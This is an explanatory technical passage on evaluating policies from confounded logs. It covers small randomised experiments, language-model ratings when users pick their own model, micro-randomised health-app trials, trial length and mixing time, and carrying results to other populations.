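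Tests on many experiments would be more informative. Benomar and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 75 to 80 per cent of a benchmark's 40 A/B tests, depending on the measure. With so few tests, the margin of error is at least 12 percentage points. A company also needs to know the size of an effect to judge whether the benefit is worth its cost. *SimGym* (2026) also compares the size of simulated and real changes, using online shops that altered their design. Its protocol excludes cases where a promotion or price change could explain the shift in customers' behaviour.

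When users change, the experiment also has to last long enough to capture the change. A simulator without habituation could exactly match a one-day experiment on the notification service, where sending and holding differ by 0.10. It would then predict the same difference on the second day, when the real difference is 0.25.

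## What does a small randomised experiment add to confounded logs?

A company can measure the effect of notifications directly by randomly assigning them within a small group of users. The users' hidden state then has no effect on who gets a notification, so this group's log is unconfounded.

A small experiment gives noisy estimates. With 200 users, the estimated first-day effect of a notification would have a standard error of 0.07, so a typical 95 per cent interval around the true −0.10 would run from −0.24 to 0.04. The experiment would need about 770 users to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The confounded log may cover millions of users, but the estimate from it is +0.26, which has the wrong sign.

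Subtracting the log's estimated bias, 0.36, from its estimate of 0.26 gives −0.10, which is just the experiment's own estimate with all of its noise. The log can help only if some pattern in it generalises. For example, if its bias varied in a simple way across many kinds of situation, a few randomised results could correct a large number of logged ones.

### When users choose their own language model

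*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies this problem for language models. People often pick the model they use, and the reasons for their choice can also affect how they rate its answers. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate that model's summaries highly.

Their causal graph has five variables: the recorded context x (such as a prompt or an article), the user's hidden state u, the chosen model a, its output m and a rating y between 0 and 1. The hidden state affects both the choice of model and the rating, but not the output. The model affects the rating only through its output. This assumes that users don't rate an answer more kindly because they know which model wrote it.

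The evaluator has three sources of data:

- a large log in which users chose their own models
- a small experiment that assigned models at random and collected ratings
- a simulator that reruns any model on stored contexts, without producing ratings.

This simulator runs the real models, so it avoids the difficulties of simulating users.

We can reuse the numbers from the notification example to show how the sources fit together. Suppose a company offers a detailed model, which gives long answers 90 per cent of the time, and a brief model, which gives them 20 per cent of the time. Long answers please 70 per cent of receptive users and 10 per cent of weary users, while short answers please 80 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. Receptive users choose the detailed model 80 per cent of the time, and weary users choose it 20 per cent of the time.

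| | Detailed model | Brief model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval if everyone used it | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Average rating in the log | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Replayed answers, scored from the log | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Replayed answers, scored from the experiment | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Scoring answers from the log ranks them in the wrong order, even though it compares long answers with long answers. This happens because most long answers in the log went to receptive users, who are easier to please.

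### The theorem and the role of the log

Let r*(x, m) be the average rating of output m in context x in the experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the value of model a in context x is

q(x, a) = E[r*(x, M)], with M drawn by rerunning model a on x.

The proof has four steps:

1. The experiment assigned models at random, and the output depends only on the context and the model. The output a person received therefore reveals nothing about their hidden state beyond what the context does, and r* averages over the normal mix of users.
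2. The same user would give the same output the same distribution of ratings in the log, in the experiment and after deployment. So r* still applies if the company gives everyone model a.
3. The simulator produces outputs with the same frequencies as the deployed model, so averaging r* over its outputs gives q(x, a). The experiment must have covered the kinds of output that the simulator produces.
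4. The experiment drew its contexts from the population of interest, so averaging q(x, a) over them gives the model's overall value.

This argument does not use the log. The log's average rating for an output comes from people who chose a model that tends to write such outputs.

The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment. For those, the plain average rating of each model would also approach the right value, because the experiment assigned them at random. Scoring outputs is more precise because a rating of one model's long answer also provides information about the other model's long answers. With 200 ratings in the example above, this cuts the standard error of the difference between the models from 0.070 to 0.049, as doubling the size of the experiment would. The same reasoning should extend to a new model if its answers resemble ones people have already rated, though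 Jin and Syrgkanis do not make this claim.

Real answers are not simply long or short, so the evaluator has to fit r* as a function of the text. A log can help with this. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six estimators:

- *Experiment only* ignores the log.
- *Log only* ignores the experiment.
- *Pooling* fits one model to both sources and uses the experiment to choose how much weight the log gets.
- *Correction* fits a model to the log and uses the experiment to estimate its errors.
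- *Pooled correction* estimates those errors from both sources.
- *Representation* uses the log to learn a short description of each output, then fits ratings from the experiment to that description.

### No estimator won everywhere

The main measure in these tests is *regret*, the average loss in score from recommending the model with the highest estimate in each context instead of the one that is actually best.

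A semi-synthetic test used real news articles, generated summaries and a reward formula the researchers wrote. Its 24 settings varied the strength of confounding, the size of the log (2,000 or 20,000 records) and the size of the experiment (20 or 100 ratings). Pooling had the lowest regret in 12 settings, experiment only in five, log only in four, correction in two and pooled correction in one. With the large log and 20 randomised ratings, pooling was best at every strength of confounding. With the large log and 100 ratings, experiment only was best in five of six settings. The margins were small, at most 0.0021 between the best and second-best methods on a scale from 0 to 1.

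The summarisation benchmark used 48 difficult news articles, 20 summarising systems and scores from a language-model judge. Jin and Syrgkanis sampled both the logs and the experiments from the same stored summaries. In the table, excess regret is the average percentage by which an estimator's regret exceeded the best estimator's in each setting. The last column gives the root-mean-square error in the models' estimated overall values, averaged over experiments with 100, 200 and 800 ratings.

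| Estimator | Excess regret | Error in model values |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 4.8% | 0.048 |
| Log only | 7.9% | 0.048 |
| Correction | 7.9% | – |
| Experiment only | 8.8% | 0.084 |
| Pooled correction | 24.0% | – |
| Representation | 77.6% | 0.020 |

The representation estimator was the worst at recommending a model for each article but the best at estimating the models' overall values. The estimator with the lowest regret may therefore be a poor choice for off-policy evaluation.

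With 2,000 log records and 20 randomised ratings, pooling the two gave a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better than pooling, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. But the log alone also gave 0.0128, so the artificial confounding did little harm to recommendations in this benchmark. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of how much an experiment helps when the log is seriously misleading.

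A harder simulation combined strong self-selection with a deliberately poor reward model. Adding a doubly robust correction from the experiment cut the error in model values from 0.074 to 0.035 with 400 randomised ratings, and from 0.066 to 0.015 with 3,200.

In the coding benchmark, which used stored patches for real software bugs, the best estimator depended on the definition of the reward. When the reward added up scores for a patch's size, locality and focus and ignored whether it fixed the bug, the representation estimator's regret was 0.0039 lower than that of the better of pooling and log only. When the reward gave full weight to fixing the bug, the representation estimator's regret was 0.0415 higher than that of the better of the two. The description it learned from the log covered the style of a patch but contained little information about whether the patch worked.

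### Why the theorem stops at one round

Step 1 of the proof relies on *stateless* generation, in which the model's output depends only on the recorded input and chance. This assumption is reasonable for a single request. In a conversation, a tired user may write a curt reply, and the model may respond with a shorter answer.

If the recorded context contains only the opening message, the hidden state affects the output. Suppose the models in the experiment gave long answers to 80 per cent of receptive users and 20 per cent of weary ones. Long answers would then score 0.58 and short ones 0.32, the same misleading figures that the fitted weights gave for sending and holding. Random assignment of models does not prevent this, because the confounding is between the user's state and the output. Each model's plain average rating would still be correct.

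Recording the whole conversation as context solves this problem but creates another. A simulator can show how a new model would answer the tenth message in a stored conversation, but the user wrote that message after nine answers from the old model. Scores can also go out of date. If long answers tired people as notifications do, only 34 per cent of users would approve of a second long answer, but a one-round experiment would still give a score of 0.40. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore restrict their result to single-round use and leave longer interactions to future work.

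### Randomising at every decision

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to study repeated interaction. Micro-randomised trials do this and make a new random choice at each decision. In a large recent example, *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake Among Patients*, Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026) analysed 287 people with high blood pressure who used a health app for up to six months. Four times a day, the app had a 25 per cent chance of sending a notification about either exercise or diet. This gave 187,517 decision points.

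Exercise notifications changed the number of steps in the next hour by an estimated 1 per cent (95 per cent interval −2 to 4 per cent). Diet notifications had no clear effect on reported low-sodium food choices over the next 24 hours. But they nearly doubled use of the app within an hour, so an evaluator who defined the reward as opening the app would have judged them successful.

The trial was part of a larger one, which randomly assigned 602 people to the app or to a control group that monitored their own blood pressure. The app as a whole reduced sodium intake and increased physical activity, but it did not lower blood pressure compared with the control group. Its other features may explain the changes in behaviour, or notifications may work over longer periods than an hour or a day.

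An average over six months can also hide a response that fades. If notifications raised step counts by 6 per cent in the first month and had no effect afterwards, the average would be 1 per cent, the same as the trial's estimate. The lack of an average effect on steps therefore does not show whether the response faded. Researchers can check for fading by letting the estimated effect vary with time, as Golbus and colleagues did in an exploratory analysis.

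Falling use of an app does not by itself show that its prompts are losing their effect, because people may stop for reasons unrelated to the prompts. In a 28-day trial of an app for gambling problems, *Acceptability of the content and functionality of a just-in-time adaptive intervention* found that 98.3 per cent of participants used the app in the first week and 48.3 per cent in the fourth. The app randomised people only after they completed a short questionnaire, so if weary users stop answering, estimates from the last week describe only those who stayed.

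### How long a trial has to run

Many trials are too short to show the changes that matter to a company. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes a ten-day trial of prompts for people trying to stop smoking. In a 60-day trial of therapy messages, *Personalizing digital mental health* measured mood three hours after each message. Even in a long trial, a three-hour window can miss slow changes unless researchers also analyse later outcomes.

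The mixing time t₀, Hu and Wager's measure of how slowly the effect of the past fades, is a rough guide to how long a trial should run. The table shows how much of the eventual change in users' states would happen by the end of a trial that keeps each person on one policy.

| Mixing time | 10-day trial | 28-day trial | 180-day trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 days | 63% | 94% | 100% |
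| 100 days | 10% | 24% | 83% |
| 365 days | 3% | 7% | 39% |

A trial has to last about three times the mixing time, t₀, to capture 95 per cent of the change. That is practical for passing fatigue, but hardly practical for a loss of trust that takes a year to fade. Researchers rarely know t₀ in advance, but if the effect is still growing when the trial ends, the trial was probably too short.

Even a long trial may not show the effects of a sustained policy if it makes a new random choice at every decision, because participants settle into the states produced by that mixture of actions. In the blood-pressure trial, a person had about a 1 in 3,150 chance of going a week without a notification. The whole trial would contain only about two such weeks, so it provides almost no evidence about a policy of sending no notifications for a month.

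A trial can also leave out an action. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* describes a plan to randomise people who have not yet logged a meal among three kinds of reminder. All three send a message, so the trial could compare wordings but could not show what would happen without reminders.

An experiment covers sustained policies better if it randomises less often. If the notification service tossed a coin for each user every day for five days, only 1 user in 32 would get a notification on all five. If it tossed the coin once for each user and kept to the result, half the users would. By the fifth day, their return rate would be 0.27, close to the long-run value of 0.25. But this design provides little evidence about policies that vary their actions from day to day.

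### Carrying results to another population

The people in a trial may differ from the people the policy will affect. In the blood-pressure trial, 242 of the 287 participants came from a university health system in Ann Arbor and 45 from community clinics in Flint. The Flint group was on average 12 years younger and took about 1,400 fewer steps a day before the trial.

Bridge functions can sometimes adjust for such differences. In the notification example, the outcome bridge for sending was 0.8 after a long session and −0.2 after a short one. Suppose the service expands to a country where only a third of users are receptive, so half of all sessions are long. Applying the old bridge to the new sessions gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.30, which is the correct value of always sending there.

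This works only if users in each state behave the same way in both countries. Suppose half of the new users are receptive, but slow connections reduce their chance of a long session from 0.9 to 0.7. Half of the sessions are again long, so the estimate is still 0.30, but the true value is 0.40.

In October 2026, Liao and colleagues published a method for cases in which no single source matches the target population. For example, health officials planning for a flu strain may have data on that strain from other regions and data on related strains from their own. The method combines two confounded logs using a recorded variable W that the action does not affect:

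- Source 1 must share the target's reward mechanism, meaning how rewards depend on the recorded situation, the action and W. For decisions over several steps, it must also share how the next situation arises.
- Source 2 must share the target's distribution of W in each recorded situation.

The logging policies can differ in both sources. The evaluator uses instruments in source 1 to find a bridge h, then averages it over W in source 2:

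The function h satisfies E₁[h(W, a, x) − r | instruments] = 0, and the expected reward of action a in situation x is E₂[h(W, a, x) | x].

The usual conditions on instruments apply, including that the action has the same effect in every hidden state. The instruments must also be informative enough to determine h, and Source 1 must contain the values of W that are common in the target population.

Liao and colleagues tested the method on simulated data that met these conditions. For a single decision, the error in estimated rewards fell from about 1.7 with 250 records per source to 0.085 with 16,000. Without the instruments, the error was about 0.30 however much data they used, and with source 1 alone it was about 0.24. In a five-step problem, the value of the policy learned with the full method fell short of the best possible by 0.119 with 1,000 trajectories per source and by 0.005 with 32,000.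 Without the instruments, the shortfall stayed near 0.055.

The multi-step version assumes that, under a new policy, the next recorded state depends only on the current recorded state, the action and random noise. Unrecorded fatigue that builds up over several days breaks this assumption, even if users in both populations tire in the same way.
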